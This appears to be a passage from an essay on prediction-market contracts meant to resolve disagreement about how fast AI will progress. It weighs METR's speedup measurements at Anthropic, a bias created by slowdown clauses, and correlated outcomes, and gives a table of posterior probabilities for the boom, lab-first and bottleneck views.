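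The speedup contract provides most of the information, so it is uncomfortable that it depends on one nonprofit, METR, having access to one company, Anthropic. Anthropic decides whether METR comes back and what it may publish. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of its pace, but settling the contract on a company's measurement of itself would be worse than cancelling it. Measurement may also fail even if Anthropic cooperates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". If METR runs out of tests that the strongest models can fail, Ana's contract lapses in the case where she was most likely to win.

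The slowdown clause has the same bias. Suppose Ana gives a fourfold speedup a 60% chance if nobody intervenes. She thinks companies or governments will impose a pause half the time if progress is that fast, but only 10% of the time if it isn't. The contract then runs to the end and resolves yes in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases, and no in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. If it runs to the end, her chance of winning is only 45%, so she should refuse any price above that. A published forecast of what would happen without a slowdown corresponds to Ana's 60%, not her 45%. The probabilities in the table don't adjust for this.

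Several contracts are also correlated. More money for computing power lowers loss and helps research, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power, so Ana couldn't count loss, speedup and revenue as three separate successes. Speedup and productivity overlap as well. Separately, they would yield 0.77 and 0.43 bits for boom over bottleneck, or 1.20 in all, but together they yield only 0.97 because the speedup already partly predicts the productivity result. The conditional bet adds nothing once both results are known, but it lets people who agree about the speedup bet on the economy. It yields 0.49 bits for boom over lab-first if it runs, or 0.29 after allowing for the 40% chance that it doesn't.

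### What each pattern would favour

The open-weight lag can mislead and loss is weak evidence, so the verdict depends mostly on speedup and productivity. The table shows how confident an observer who started with equal trust in the three views should be after each pair of results.

| Speedup reaches 4 | Productivity rises 8% | Boom | Lab-first | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 71% | 21% | 7% |
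| Yes | No | 32% | 55% | 13% |
| No | Yes | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| No | No | 24% | 24% | 53% |

A fourfold speedup would count against the bottleneck view whatever the economy did. But if productivity then stayed ordinary, the boom view would still have about a one-in-three chance of being right, because its supporters had given only even odds to such a quick effect. They could reasonably say that 2028 was too early. A contract that used the 2030 average instead of 2028 would make that argument harder to make.

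An observer who trusts the three views equally should think it about 51% likely that neither threshold is reached. That result would raise the probability of the bottleneck view only from a third to about a half, but the weaker contracts would then help show which bottleneck mattered. If revenue still quadruples, customers are adopting AI quickly and the obstacle lies in research itself. If loss also falls by 0.10, pretraining is improving without a large contribution from AI, as gw's explanation predicts while the backlog lasts. If METR finds a fourfold speedup but revenue grows slowly, Newman was wrong about the laboratories, and people who expect slow adoption elsewhere were right.
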